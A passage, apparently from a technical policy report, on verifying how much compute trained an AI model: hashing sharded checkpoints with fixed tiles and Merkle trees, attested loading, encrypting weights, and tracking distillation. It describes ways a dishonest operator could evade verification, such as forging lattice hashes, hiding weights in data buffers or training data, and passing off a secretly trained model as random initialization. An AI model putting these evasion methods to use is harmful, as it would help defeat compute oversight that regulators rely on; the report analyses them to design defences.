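MIRI's design is still a draft, and nobody has built the complete system. It depends on guards or cameras at the site, random inspections of the equipment, and measures against hidden radio and power-line signals. The target for total cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. An innocent fault could also cause a failed check, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate one. Even so, this is the most convincing safeguard against an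 operator with unlimited access to its own chips, because the verifier's conclusion doesn't depend on anything those chips report about themselves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the isolated room unnecessary, since the operator could prove that it had carried out a step correctly without showing anyone the weights. But these proofs take far longer to produce than the training steps they verify. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured a system that proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB A100 GPU, the proof took 38 seconds with an input of 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048, or about 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At the upper figure, proving one step in 11,000 would double a run's computing time.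 Peigné and colleagues think they can avoid most of this work by proving only randomly chosen parts of randomly chosen steps. The operator would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, repeat a step when challenged, and prove that sampled entries were consistent with those hashes. They estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and frontier developers rely heavily on both.

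### What replay still needs from a hash chain

Replay works only if the operator commits to hashes of its saved states before learning which steps the verifier will check. Otherwise, the operator would only have to make those steps look right. A signed chain prevents this if the verifier receives the latest hash before choosing the steps. Peigné and colleagues add that hashes made by the operator alone could describe a consistent computation that never took place on the declared machines, so they also want independent evidence, such as hashes of the network traffic.

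The chain also supplies the history from before the job began. Replaying a job's steps shows that each state led to the next, but not where the starting weights came from. In *Training Witnesses*, the verifier has the full starting state. That state could be a model already trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and every later step would still replay correctly. Jia and colleagues allow a job to start either from random weights or from a model with a valid proof of its own. The second option creates a parent link, and a verifier has to follow these links back to random weights and add up the compute of each job along the way. The link would also let an honest operator resume after a crash without the abandoned session counting as a failure.

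A replay starts from a full checkpoint, which is far larger than its hash and must be stored until the verifier has chosen which steps to check. Saving the 980 GB checkpoint at each of the 1.25 million steps would take more than an exabyte. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take about 1.2 petabytes, which a large developer can afford. But to check a step just before the next save, the auditors would first have to repeat almost 1,000 others, which would take their 72 GPUs about two days. *Training Witnesses* avoids the storage by replaying steps immediately, but the replay has to run on the operator's machine.

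The auditors' cluster will also divide the model differently from the training cluster. A state that 8,192 accelerators saved in thousands of shards must have the same hash when 72 accelerators recompute it, or an honest operator will fail the audit.

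## Whether one hash can identify a checkpoint stored in many pieces

AI developers routinely move checkpoints between clusters of different sizes. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this happened over six months on the AI platform of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. There were 1,870 moves to resume a pre-training job, 13,080 to pass a model from one stage of training to another, and 19,844 to evaluate a model. Excluding evaluations, which don't train the model, that is about 80 moves a day. If each one changed the checkpoint's hash, about 80 of the company's jobs each day would appear to a verifier to start from unknown weights.

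### How training software divides a checkpoint

A model's weights sit in tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as matrices. Large jobs combine several ways of sharing the work among chips, and each affects how the tensors end up in shards:

- Data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data, and the groups then combine their gradients. The checkpoint needs only one of the copies.
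- Pipeline parallelism. Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers, so a shard contains whole tensors.
- Tensor parallelism. The software splits individual matrices among chips, some by rows and others by columns.
- Fully sharded training. Chips that would otherwise hold identical copies keep only a slice each. Some versions lay the numbers from several tensors end to end and cut the line into equal pieces, so a cut can fall in the middle of a row.

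ByteDance trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs this way. It split the matrices 8 ways and the layers into 16 stages, so each of the 70 copies of the model took up 128 GPUs. The software also chooses which copy's GPUs write each tensor to storage, and ByteCheckpoint spreads this work across the copies to save time.

A checkpoint that simply stores each chip's shard is tied to the layout that produced it. According to *Universal Checkpointing* (2024), loading it on a different number of GPUs causes errors because the names and shapes no longer match. ByteDance engineers used to write conversion scripts, the longest of which had 3,193 lines. Converting a checkpoint before resuming a job took 31 minutes on average.

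Newer software, including a tool in the widely used PyTorch training library, rearranges the checkpoint while loading it. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) explains that each process writes at least one file, and a separate metadata file lists each tensor's full size and the position and size of every piece. When a job with a different layout loads the checkpoint, each process works out which saved pieces overlap its new shard and reads only the parts it needs.

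### Why hashing the files fails

Suppose a 4×4 matrix W contains the numbers 1 to 16, row by row. A job on two chips saves it as two row shards, so one file contains 1 to 8 and the other 9 to 16. The next job runs on four chips and splits the matrix by columns. Its shards contain 1, 5, 9, 13; 2, 6, 10, 14; 3, 7, 11, 15; and 4, 8, 12, 16.

If two jobs save the same weights but split them so that no shard from one has the same bytes as a shard from the other, none of the shard hashes match. A Merkle root computed from those hashes also differs. The hashes may change even if the layout doesn't, because the files contain formatting as well as weights. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that saved states will stay compatible between versions, so a software update could change the files too.

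### Hashing tiles instead of files

The remedy is to hash small pieces of each tensor whose boundaries stay the same in every layout. For this matrix, tiles two rows high and one column wide work well:

| Tile | Values | Holder with two row shards | Holder with four column shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁: rows 1–2, column 1 | 1, 5 | Chip 1 | Chip 1 |
| L₂: rows 1–2, column 2 | 2, 6 | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
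| L₃: rows 1–2, column 3 | 3, 7 | Chip 1 | Chip 3 |
| L₄: rows 1–2, column 4 | 4, 8 | Chip 1 | Chip 4 |
| L₅: rows 3–4, column 1 | 9, 13 | Chip 2 | Chip 1 |
| L₆: rows 3–4, column 2 | 10, 14 | Chip 2 | Chip 2 |
| L₇: rows 3–4, column 3 | 11, 15 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
| L₈: rows 3–4, column 4 | 12, 16 | Chip 2 | Chip 4 |

The recorder hashes each tile together with a label:

Lᵢ = H(tensor name | position | shape | number format | values)

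For the first tile, that is H(W | row 1, column 1 | 2×1 | FP32 | 1, 5). The recorder then arranges the eight hashes in the order of the table and combines them in pairs:

R = H( H( H(L₁|L₂) | H(L₃|L₄) ) | H( H(L₅|L₆) | H(L₇|L₈) ) )

In both layouts, every tile lies entirely within one shard, so the chips compute the same eight hashes and the same root R. With row shards, each chip can compute half the tree by itself. With column shards, chip 1 holds L₁ and L₅, which belong to different halves of the tree, so the chips have to exchange tile hashes, but not weights.

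The labels matter because the same bytes can represent different weights. For example, the 16 bits that encode 1.0 in BF16 encode 1.875 in FP16. The position label keeps anyone from moving a tile to another part of the matrix undetected. Two of PyTorch's training modes can give the same weights different names, so the recorder should use PyTorch's functions for restoring the names from the undivided model.

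A practical tile would be much larger, since a 32-byte hash for every 8 bytes of weights would take up four times as much space as the weights. A tile of 64×64 BF16 weights takes up 8,192 bytes. At that size, the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model has about 120 million tiles, and their hashes take up 3.8 GB, or 0.4% of the checkpoint.

Fully sharded training can still cut through a tile. Wan and colleagues give the example of a 3×2 matrix divided into two shards of three numbers each, which splits the middle row. ByteCheckpoint describes such a shard as several small rectangles, so it can save the shard without first reassembling the matrix. To hash a divided tile, the chips on either side of the cut would have to bring its pieces together. In a matrix 8,192 columns wide, one cut can affect a band of 64 rows, which is 1 MB of BF16 weights. The transfer is small, but it has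 to be protected, or the operator could swap the pieces on the way.

### How thousands of devices agree on one root

No chip sees the whole checkpoint, so the recorders have to build the tree together. One of them would act as coordinator:

1. Each recorder hashes the tiles on its own chip. It sends the labels and hashes to the coordinator over an attested connection, along with the job number and training step. The step number prevents a mixture of shards from two different saves.
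2. The coordinator checks that the tiles cover the whole checkpoint.
3. The coordinator builds the tree and sends back the root, with the hashes each recorder needs to find its own tiles in the tree.
4. Each recorder checks its tiles and approves the root, and the coordinator signs the record.

ByteDance's experience suggests that collecting the messages takes some planning. With 8,960 GPUs, collecting them through NVIDIA's communication library sometimes made the job hang or run out of GPU memory. A central coordinator on a different system then failed when the job grew to tens of thousands of GPUs. Wan and colleagues solved this by collecting messages first within each machine and then within increasingly large groups of machines. Hashes could be collected the same way.

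For the second step, the recorders can reuse checks that training software already makes. PyTorch's planning code, in Debian's copy of *default_planner.py*, checks that every piece lies within its tensor, that no two pieces overlap, and that the pieces' sizes add up to the tensor's. If one of the two row shards of W is missing, only 8 of the 16 numbers are present. If column 3 is missing and column 2 appears twice, the total is still 16, but the overlap check catches the mistake. These checks would miss a tensor that no process reports, so the root should also cover a complete list of tensors and their shapes.

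Data parallelism creates harmless duplicates of the model, but when a job loads a checkpoint, the recorders should still hash every copy and accept duplicate tiles only if their hashes are identical. If they hashed only one copy, an operator could put random weights in that copy and trained weights in another, wait for the recorder to finish, and then overwrite the random copy with the trained one. The chips hash their copies at the same time, so checking the extra copies hardly slows the job.

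The rest of the checkpoint doesn't fit neatly into tiles. The software that supplies training data keeps a buffer of text or images waiting to be used, and ByteCheckpoint splits or merges these buffers when the number of model copies changes. Because this can change a buffer's hash without any tampering, the buffers need their own branch of the tree, which doesn't have to match when a later job loads the checkpoint. The recorder still can't ignore them, because ByteDance's buffers for video models grew as large as 20 GB, enough to hide 10 billion BF16 weights.

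### Saving while training continues

Writing a large checkpoint to storage takes much longer than a training step, so most large jobs save in the background. PyTorch copies the state, normally to the host's memory, and then writes the copy to storage while training continues. For ByteDance's 405-billion-parameter model, the complete save took 51 seconds but interrupted training for 0.59 seconds.

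The recorder must not hash the live weights after training resumes, because it might hash some tiles before an update and others after it, and the root would then describe a state that never existed. It can hash the weights on the GPU during the pause or hash the copy afterward. If it hashes the copy, the copy must stay in protected memory until the hash is finished, and the software must write the files from that same copy.

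One failed process can make an entire checkpoint unusable, so training software checks that every shard has arrived. At around 10,000 GPUs, the usual check held up training for about 20 seconds each time. Wan and colleagues moved this check to the background. The recorder could sign the root as soon as it is ready and confirm later that the save was complete. A record of a failed save does no harm, because no job can load that checkpoint.

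Some systems save checkpoints without copying the weights from the GPU. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, describes one that captures the gradients as they cross the network and sends them to a separate group of ordinary processors, which keep their own copy of the model and apply each update to it. The saved checkpoint comes from these machines, which a recorder on the GPU can't monitor. The verifier would need a recorder on them too, and its hashes would match the GPUs' only if both kinds of processor rounded every update identically.

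### Could the order of the hashes stop mattering?

A Merkle tree requires the devices to put their hashes in an agreed order. Other methods let them combine the hashes in any order, as PAL\*M does for training data. The simplest, PyTorch's built-in *torch.hash_tensor*, converts each number to 64 bits and combines them all with XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit. This can catch accidental damage, but it offers no protection against a dishonest operator, because swapping any two weights or transposing the whole matrix W leaves the result unchanged.

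A lattice hash is much stronger. It turns each block into a list of 16-bit numbers using a cryptographic hash, then adds the lists together, dropping anything that overflows 16 bits:

S = h(1 | b₁) + h(2 | b₂) + … + h(n | bₙ) mod 2^16

Here bᵢ is the block at position i. Each device can add up the hashes of its own blocks and send one partial sum. If a block changes, the device subtracts the old hash and adds the new one. Facebook developed its version, LtHash, to protect updates as they spread through its configuration system, and released the code with *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019).

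The sum must be long enough to prevent forgery. An operator can flip the last bit of many weights with almost no effect on the model, which produces millions of variants of every block. A known attack on sums of hashes can then pick one variant of each block so that the total equals a chosen value. By a rough calculation, if the sum is 64 bytes long and the operator can vary 4 million blocks, the attack takes about 2^44 hash computations, which a training cluster could easily perform. The operator could then make a trained model's hash match that of a harmless one. LtHash normally uses a much longer sum, 2,048 bytes in the online demonstration *homomorphic hash*, which makes this attack infeasible.

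| | Merkle tree | Lattice hash | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 32 bytes | 2,048 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Order of the pieces | Fixed | Any | Any |
| What each device sends | Hashes of tiles or branches | One partial sum | One partial result |
| Short proof that one tile belongs | Yes | No | No |
| Protection against forgery | Strong | Strong at this length | None |

The Merkle tree seems the better choice for a lineage record because it allows spot checks and separate branches for the weights and optimizer moments. The lattice hash needs less communication, but the difference is small. Even if all 8,192 chips sent every tile hash to the coordinator, that would be less than half a megabyte per chip.

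### What the hashing costs

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models in the GPU's own memory to catch tampering with downloaded models and datasets. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to a separate thread, and combines the results into a Merkle tree or a lattice hash. The fastest version hashes the weights where they are, without first collecting them in one place. For GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, this took 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8.6 GB when the weights were collected first. A training job that fills most of the GPU's memory would have room only for the version that hashes the weights in place.

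Gan and Ghodsi ran most of their tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They compared it with a 64-core AMD processor running the sequential hashing method of Sigstore, a standard tool for signing software. With the fastest Merkle version, the GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast, and the largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. The gains were smaller with SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, but an A100 still hashed GPT2-XL 52 times as fast as the processor. Lattice hashing was up to 500 times as fast on a GPU as in a processor version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote themselves.

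These ratios somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because they compare thousands of GPU threads with a sequential method. The absolute speed is more useful here. Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds. If that time is from the SHA-3 test, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, a speed of roughly 90 GB per second.

Spoczynski and Melara, two of the designers of Atlas, have worked on the same problem at Intel. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs tuned for Intel's Xe GPUs. A model too large for one GPU's memory passes through it in chunks. Hashing on the GPU also gives an attacker less time to swap the weights after they are hashed and before they are used. Hardware attestation of the result depends on TDX Connect, Intel's technology for extending a confidential virtual machine's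 protection to an attached GPU. Their system did not yet use it.

Spoczynski and Melara report that hashing a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, which is too vague for a cost estimate. Their figure for ordinary processors is more helpful. They expect 10,000 models of 50 GB each to take 50 to 100 hours, which works out at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. A speed of 2 GB per second is therefore a reasonable assumption for one stream on a processor. For the 980 GB checkpoint, the different speeds give:

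| Speed per stream | Basis | One stream | 512 equal shards at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | Gan and Ghodsi, slowest processor test | 49 minutes | 5.8 seconds |
| 0.55 GB/s | PAL\*M's test with Llama-3.1-8B | 30 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 GB/s | Within Spoczynski and Melara's range for processors | 490 seconds | 1 second |
| 90 GB/s | Gan and Ghodsi, RTX A6000, estimated from their results | 11 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

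The 11-second figure is theoretical, because no single GPU in these tests could hold the checkpoint and the connection from the host would be slower than the hashing. The times also exclude building the upper part of the tree and exchanging messages, which at this scale could easily take longer than 0.02 seconds.

Suppose the 24-day job from the earlier examples saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 28 minutes. Hashing each checkpoint in one stream at 2 GB per second would take up 30% of the time between saves. Hashing 512 shards in parallel would take up 0.06%, even if training stopped during the hashing. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to leave the optimizer state out of the record.

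In both systems, the hash still depends on the checkpoint's layout. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four GPU models gave identical hashes, but their blocks follow each tensor's order in memory, so a column shard would produce different blocks from a row shard. In Spoczynski and Melara's multi-GPU code, each GPU hashes its own shard and a tree combines the hashes, so changing the number of GPUs would change the root. Both systems could switch to fixed tiles with little loss of speed, although nobody appears to have tested this on a real sharded training job.

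### What exact hashing cannot match

Fixed tiles make the hash independent of how the software divides a tensor, but they don't help if the tensor itself changes. PyTorch's documentation includes a short example that converts every tensor to FP16 as it saves, after which no tile would match the original.

Renaming a tensor has the same effect, because the label includes the name. PyTorch's documentation has an example of this too. Some software joins three of a layer's matrices into one so that the GPU can process them together, which changes the tensors' names, shapes and positions. An operator can also reorder a layer's internal units and adjust the next layer to match, which moves the weights but leaves the model computing the same function, apart from rounding.

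The recorder can prepare for some of these changes. Rounding FP32 weights to BF16 or FP16 follows fixed rules, so the recorder could hash the rounded versions when it saves the checkpoint and recognize them later. It could also keep a table of approved name changes. But compressing a model to 8 or 4 bits requires choosing how to scale the numbers, and the recorder can't predict every choice. For those conversions, the chain needs a separate record from a program that read both the original and the converted weights.

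## Whether weights can change between one job's save and the next job's load

A checkpoint can sit on a disk for weeks between the job that saved it and the job that loads it. The operator controls the disk, the network and every machine that can write to them. Insiders are also a risk. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance. A lineage record still doesn't require secure storage for checkpoints, provided the recorder hashes the bytes that the job actually uses. If anyone alters a single weight on the disk, the hash of the loaded checkpoint won't match any earlier record, and the verifier will see a job with an unknown parent. The operator can delete or withhold a checkpoint, but can't pass off a different one as the original.

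The company Tinfoil already works this way when it runs models for customers in confidential virtual machines. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains that startup measurements don't cover the weights, so a tool called Modelwrap packs them into a read-only volume and computes a Merkle root over it. According to Tinfoil (2026), anyone can run Modelwrap to confirm that the root belongs to the right weights. The root goes into a configuration file, and the attested startup settings include that file's hash. A Linux component called dm-verity then checks every disk read against the root. With 4 KB blocks, the tree for a 980 GB checkpoint would have four levels of hashes above the data, so each check is quick.

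Tinfoil specifies the model in advance, so reads of altered blocks fail. A training recorder could do the same if the operator named the parent checkpoint beforehand. Otherwise, it would hash whatever arrived and look for a match. The recorder would still need the tile hashes described earlier, because dm-verity's root hash covers a disk volume and changes if the same weights are packed differently.

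### Hashing the bytes that the job uses

The recorder copies a checkpoint into protected memory before hashing it, so that the operator can't swap the file between hashing and loading. But many loading programs use memory mapping and never make a full copy. If memory runs short, the system may drop parts of the file from memory and read them from disk again. The job could then train on substituted weights even though the recorder hashed the real ones.

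A loader is safe if it reads each tensor once, hashes it in protected memory and sends that same copy to the GPU. It can then discard the copy, so the checkpoint can be larger than the virtual machine's memory. Alternatively, the loader can check every read, as dm-verity does, which makes it safe to read the same data from disk more than once.

The loader also has to stay intact while it runs. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, notes that systems that rely only on static attestation are vulnerable to run-time attacks. If an attacker took over the loader after startup and made it hash one checkpoint but load another, the startup measurements would still look correct.

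Some data centers bypass the host's processor to save time. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, for example, moves data directly between storage and GPU memory. A checkpoint loaded this way would not pass through a recorder in a virtual machine, so the GPU would have to hash it. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for this case. They assume that an attacker may control the network, the user's disk and the website that distributes the model. Their tests used a compatibility mode that still sends data through the processor's memory, so they didn't test the direct path.

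NVIDIA's confidential mode currently avoids the problem. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, when a confidential virtual machine uses a single B200 GPU, a "bounce buffer" holds encrypted data on its way between the two. The checkpoint passes through the virtual machine, which can hash it before encrypting it for the GPU. But this detour slows the transfer, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that NVIDIA may have to allow more direct memory access to make confidential computing efficient across many servers. If checkpoints start going straight to the GPU, the recorder will have to hash them there or on an added processor in their path.

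### Ordinary edits that break the chain

Honest developers also change weights between jobs, and often do so on an ordinary server or workstation with no attestation. Common edits include:

- Merging: averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models.
- Quantization: storing the weights in fewer bits.
- Pruning: removing weights that contribute little to the model's answers.
- Format conversion: renaming, joining or rearranging tensors so that different software can load them.
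- Adapter folding: adding the small set of weights trained during fine-tuning into the original model.

Adapter folding shows how a small change can break every match. Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Leaving aside a scaling factor, folding them in gives

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The adapter has about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. But the product BA has the same dimensions as W, so folding it into W changes practically every tile of the matrix, and each changed tile has a new hash.

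The edits use very little compute. Averaging two models of 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 could perform in under a millisecond if memory bandwidth weren't a limit. Omitting these operations from a compute total wouldn't matter, but a missing record of the edit would hide both parent models and all the compute used to produce them.

If an edit changes only part of a model, the unchanged part can still identify the model. Sentry can produce a hash for each layer, which Gan and Ghodsi recommend for fine-tuning that changes some layers and freezes the others. A recorder that hashes tiles could likewise report that, for example, 60% of a loaded checkpoint matched an earlier one. The verifier could then treat the earlier checkpoint as a parent and count all its compute. This would mostly help honest developers, since anyone hiding a parent would make sure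 no tile matched.

### What to do about an unknown parent

The strictest rule is to refuse any checkpoint without a record. The recorder would stop the job, or the verifier would reject its result. An engineer who had folded an adapter into the weights on a workstation might discover the problem only when a job on 8,192 GPUs failed to start, leaving them idle until it was fixed. If the original files were gone, the developer would also lose the use of the edited model. Refusal would also exclude the outside models without a history that many companies build on.

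A second possible rule is that every edit must run as an attested job. The recorder would hash all the input checkpoints and the output checkpoint, and list every input as a parent. This would work the same way whatever the edit does, so researchers could keep writing their own merging scripts, as long as an approved layer handled the loading and saving. Hashing adds little time. Merging two 70-billion-parameter models in BF16 means hashing 280 GB of inputs and 140 GB of output, which takes three and a half minutes in one stream at 2 GB per second. Moving every small tool into an attested environment is the greater burden.

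This rule also lets an honest developer repair a mistake. Most edits give the same result each time, so the developer can repeat one as an attested job and get a file with the same hash as the unrecorded version. If the edit used random numbers, the developer also needs the original seed. Unrecorded training is more expensive to repair, because repeating it costs as much as the original run.

The most lenient rule would accept the unknown checkpoint but charge it with an assumed amount of compute. The difficulty is choosing the amount. Suppose a developer has trained two models, one with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 3 × 10^24. It edits the smaller one on a workstation and then trains the result with another 2 × 10^24:

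| What the verifier assumes about the parent | Total charged |
|---|---|
| It is the smaller model, as the developer says | 5 × 10^24 |
| It is the developer's larger model | 8 × 10^24 |
| It is a merger of both models | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The last assumption is the safest, but it puts the verifier's estimate for an honest developer over the European threshold when the model used half the permitted compute. That estimate is a maximum only if all the developer's chips have complete records. The verifier would have to add 7 × 10^23 FLOP for each unrecorded day on 8,192 H100s. If the checkpoint might have come from another company, the developer's own records don't give any maximum.

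Petrie and Aarne face a similar choice over unexplained data entering a FlexHEG system. They would require an auditor's explanation or a delay of months, but would also allow small amounts of unexplained data if the system logged them so that they couldn't add up over time. Neither alternative to an explanation suits checkpoints well. A developer can't reasonably wait three months to use a converted file, and file size is a poor guide to compute, since an adapter of a few hundred megabytes might come from a long reinforcement-learning run.

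Requiring attested edits seems the best general rule, because it takes honest developers minutes and keeps the ancestry exact. The verifier could keep the assumed charge for rare cases where the original is lost. Refusing everything else makes more sense under a treaty, where an unexplained checkpoint might come from a hidden cluster and no assumed charge would be safe.

### Loading an old checkpoint

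Hashing proves that a checkpoint is intact, but not that it is the latest one. Similarly, Tinfoil's optional encrypted storage for customers' own data detects changes to the data, but an attacker could restore an older copy of the disk undetected.

Loading an older checkpoint does little harm to the record of a model's lineage. Each checkpoint has its own hash and its own record, so a job that loads last month's checkpoint starts a new branch from that point. The new branch inherits the compute used up to that checkpoint. Training done after it doesn't count toward the new branch because it contributed nothing to it. Developers deliberately return to a checkpoint from before the trouble began when a run goes wrong.

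Someone could also mix old and new pieces of the disk. The mixture's Merkle root would match no saved checkpoint, but each tile would match a tile from one of two saves. The recorder should then list both checkpoints as parents. If they came from the same run, the later one already includes the earlier one's compute, so listing both doesn't change the total. An old copy is much more dangerous when it replaces the log of records, because it could remove the records of recent jobs.

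### Signing a checkpoint or encrypting it

A signed hash lets a verifier recognize a checkpoint, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a copy. Suppose an operator runs the first of the three jobs in the original example, using 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, then copies the checkpoint to a cluster the verifier doesn't know about and runs the other two jobs there. The first job's record remains valid and shows a model below the threshold. If the finished model were loaded on a recorded machine, it would have an unknown parent, but the operator could keep using it on the hidden cluster.

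Encryption can limit such copying. The recorder would encrypt each checkpoint before it left protected memory, and only an attested loader could obtain the key. The hidden cluster could still train a model, but it would have to start from scratch and use all 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10^25.

NVIDIA already provides the basic mechanism for developers who don't trust the company hosting their model. The model stays encrypted until the hardware proves through attestation that its environment is secure, and a key broker then releases the key into protected memory. In compute verification, however, the operator may own the model, and if the operator also runs the key broker, it can give the key to any machine. The verifier needs some control over which machines get the key, or at least proof that the broker follows the agreed rule.

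Petrie and colleagues would have FlexHEG devices encrypt weights before releasing them. The devices could also specify which other devices may decrypt the weights. One state could then let another run its model on approved devices while preventing it from copying the model or removing its safeguards. Baker and colleagues add that on-chip features or network taps might show that a powerful model has stayed contained and that the verifier knows of all its uses. They doubt that power meters or staff interviews could do the same for small deployments.

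Encryption burdens developers much more than hashing does. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, every component that can see unencrypted weights has to be inside the attested boundary. That would include each merging script, testing tool and server that answers users' questions. A developer that lost the key would also lose the model. A verifier that could withhold keys could stop a company's work, so a treaty would probably need several parties to share control of them. Hashes and penalties are usually enough for a domestic regulator. Encryption is worth considering when the main worry is that a secret cluster could finish training a model that a declared cluster started.

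### Moving checkpoints between data centers

A checkpoint can travel between sites over an untrusted network for the same reason it can be stored on an untrusted disk. If the hash in the second site's load record matches the hash in the first site's save record, the second site loaded the state that the first site saved. The sites only have to send their records to the same verifier.

Hashes could also be matched for network traffic. Cankaya wants an operator to be able to explain everything that leaves a monitored group of machines by what went in. A reader of the draft asked whether this would rule out training across several data centers, and suggested allowing it if all the sites were monitored and the hashes of data leaving one matched the hashes of data entering another. Cankaya called this case tricky because such links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. As a fallback,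 Cankaya suggested sampling the optical fibers at random, so that the operator couldn't predict which link the verifier would check. Cankaya also expects the largest new clusters to make training across sites unnecessary.

Checkpoints are much easier to match than the traffic of a shared training run. In the earlier example, a 980 GB checkpoint every 28 minutes averages 0.6 GB per second. If two sites exchanged BF16 gradients at every step, each would send 140 GB every 1.7 seconds, or about 82 GB per second. Some training methods exchange updates less often but still send far more data than an occasional checkpoint.

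Because that exchange is so frequent, the verifier can also limit it by delaying incoming data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of even a few seconds might be enough to hinder an unauthorized attempt to combine two training runs in parallel. A job that exchanged gradients every 1.7 seconds would spend most of its time waiting, while copying a checkpoint would take only a few seconds longer.

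Unlike load and save records, exit and entry hashes can reveal that a terabyte left one site and no monitored site received it. The operator then has to say where it went, and would also have to explain backups, released models and customers' downloads. Cankaya's taps hash groups of network packets without identifying which file they belong to, so sending the same checkpoint twice could produce different hashes. The operator would have to declare which traffic was a checkpoint, and an auditor could then compare the checkpoint's Merkle root with the save record.

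### When learning arrives as data

A chain of checkpoints tracks weights, but a model can also gain from earlier training through its training data, most clearly in distillation. If the student model starts from random weights, its record correctly shows no parent checkpoint, even though much of its ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher.

How much distillation matters depends on the rule. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total but counts the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is less than 2% of a job of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well within the Commission's 30% margin, so a chain that missed it would still give nearly the right legal total. The omission would matter more under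 a treaty meant to limit what models can do, because a developer could use a very large run to improve a student model without passing on any weights.

If the teacher runs on a recorded machine, its record would contain the hashes of its weights and of the text it produced, and the student's record would contain the hash of the same text, which can connect the two models. But developers filter, shorten and mix their data, which changes the hash, so the records no longer match. Editing weights causes the same problem. Developers also buy data or collect it from the web, where nobody has recorded which text came from a model.

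Data could also conceal the weights, and synthetic data may be generated inside the cluster and never leave it. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to analyze what the chips do internally as well as what goes in and out.

One of their proposed checks would make the operator show where a random sample of its data came from. The operator might give an item's position in a large public dataset, name the company that supplied it, or hand over the program that generated it. The sample has to be fairly large because the weights would be a small fraction of a large dataset. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 TB, and the 140 GB of BF16 weights would be less than 0.2% of that. A sample of 300 equal-sized items would have about a 41% chance of including part of the weights, and a sample of 2,000 about a 97% chance. The auditor would also have to recognize that something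 was wrong with the item.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that each of these explanations can fail. Someone could plant information in a public dataset before the operator collects it. Requiring old datasets would help, but models trained on them might perform worse. A supplier could collude with the operator, though a whistleblower would be more likely if many suppliers were involved. For synthetic data, the auditor has to check the program that generated it and that program's inputs.

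Another check concerns the training code. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to follow the usual structure of gradient descent, in which one function calculates the gradients and another updates the weights using only those gradients. If W is the weights, g the gradients and u the update function,

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The update function doesn't receive the data, so it can't directly copy weights hidden there. The verifier could then concentrate on the code that does read the data. This separation makes hidden weights harder to use but has no effect on distillation, which is ordinary gradient descent on text that another model generated.

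The FlexHEG proposal calls the general problem FLOP "laundering." Requiring an auditor to confirm that people wrote the data would cover both distillation and hidden weights, but synthetic data is now so widely used that few developers could accept this requirement for a whole training run. Requiring data to be several months old would slow an operator down, but the operator could still use a teacher model's answers once they were old enough.

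*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to limit the hidden information that leaves a cluster. The verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic and challenges the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for hidden information. If the permitted computation gives each token a probability of 99%, the unexplained part is −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits per token. At that rate, hiding 140 GB of weights in the output would take roughly 77 trillion tokens. The limit applies only to information that the declared computation doesn't explain, so a declared teacher model's answers, which are fully explained, can still leave the cluster and be used to train another model.

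## How a verifier can know that a chain began from random weights

Every line of parent links ends at a job that loaded no checkpoint. The verifier counts no earlier compute for that job, so an operator has the most to gain by cheating there. An operator could secretly train a model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, present the result as the random starting weights of a new job, and train it with another 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The chain would be complete and correctly signed, but its total would include only the second run and so fall below the European threshold.

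Jia and colleagues anticipated a version of this trick, in which a thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims to have started from a "lucky" initialization. Shavit notes that an operator could also explain away a snapshot of a chip's memory by claiming that it shows the initial random weights.

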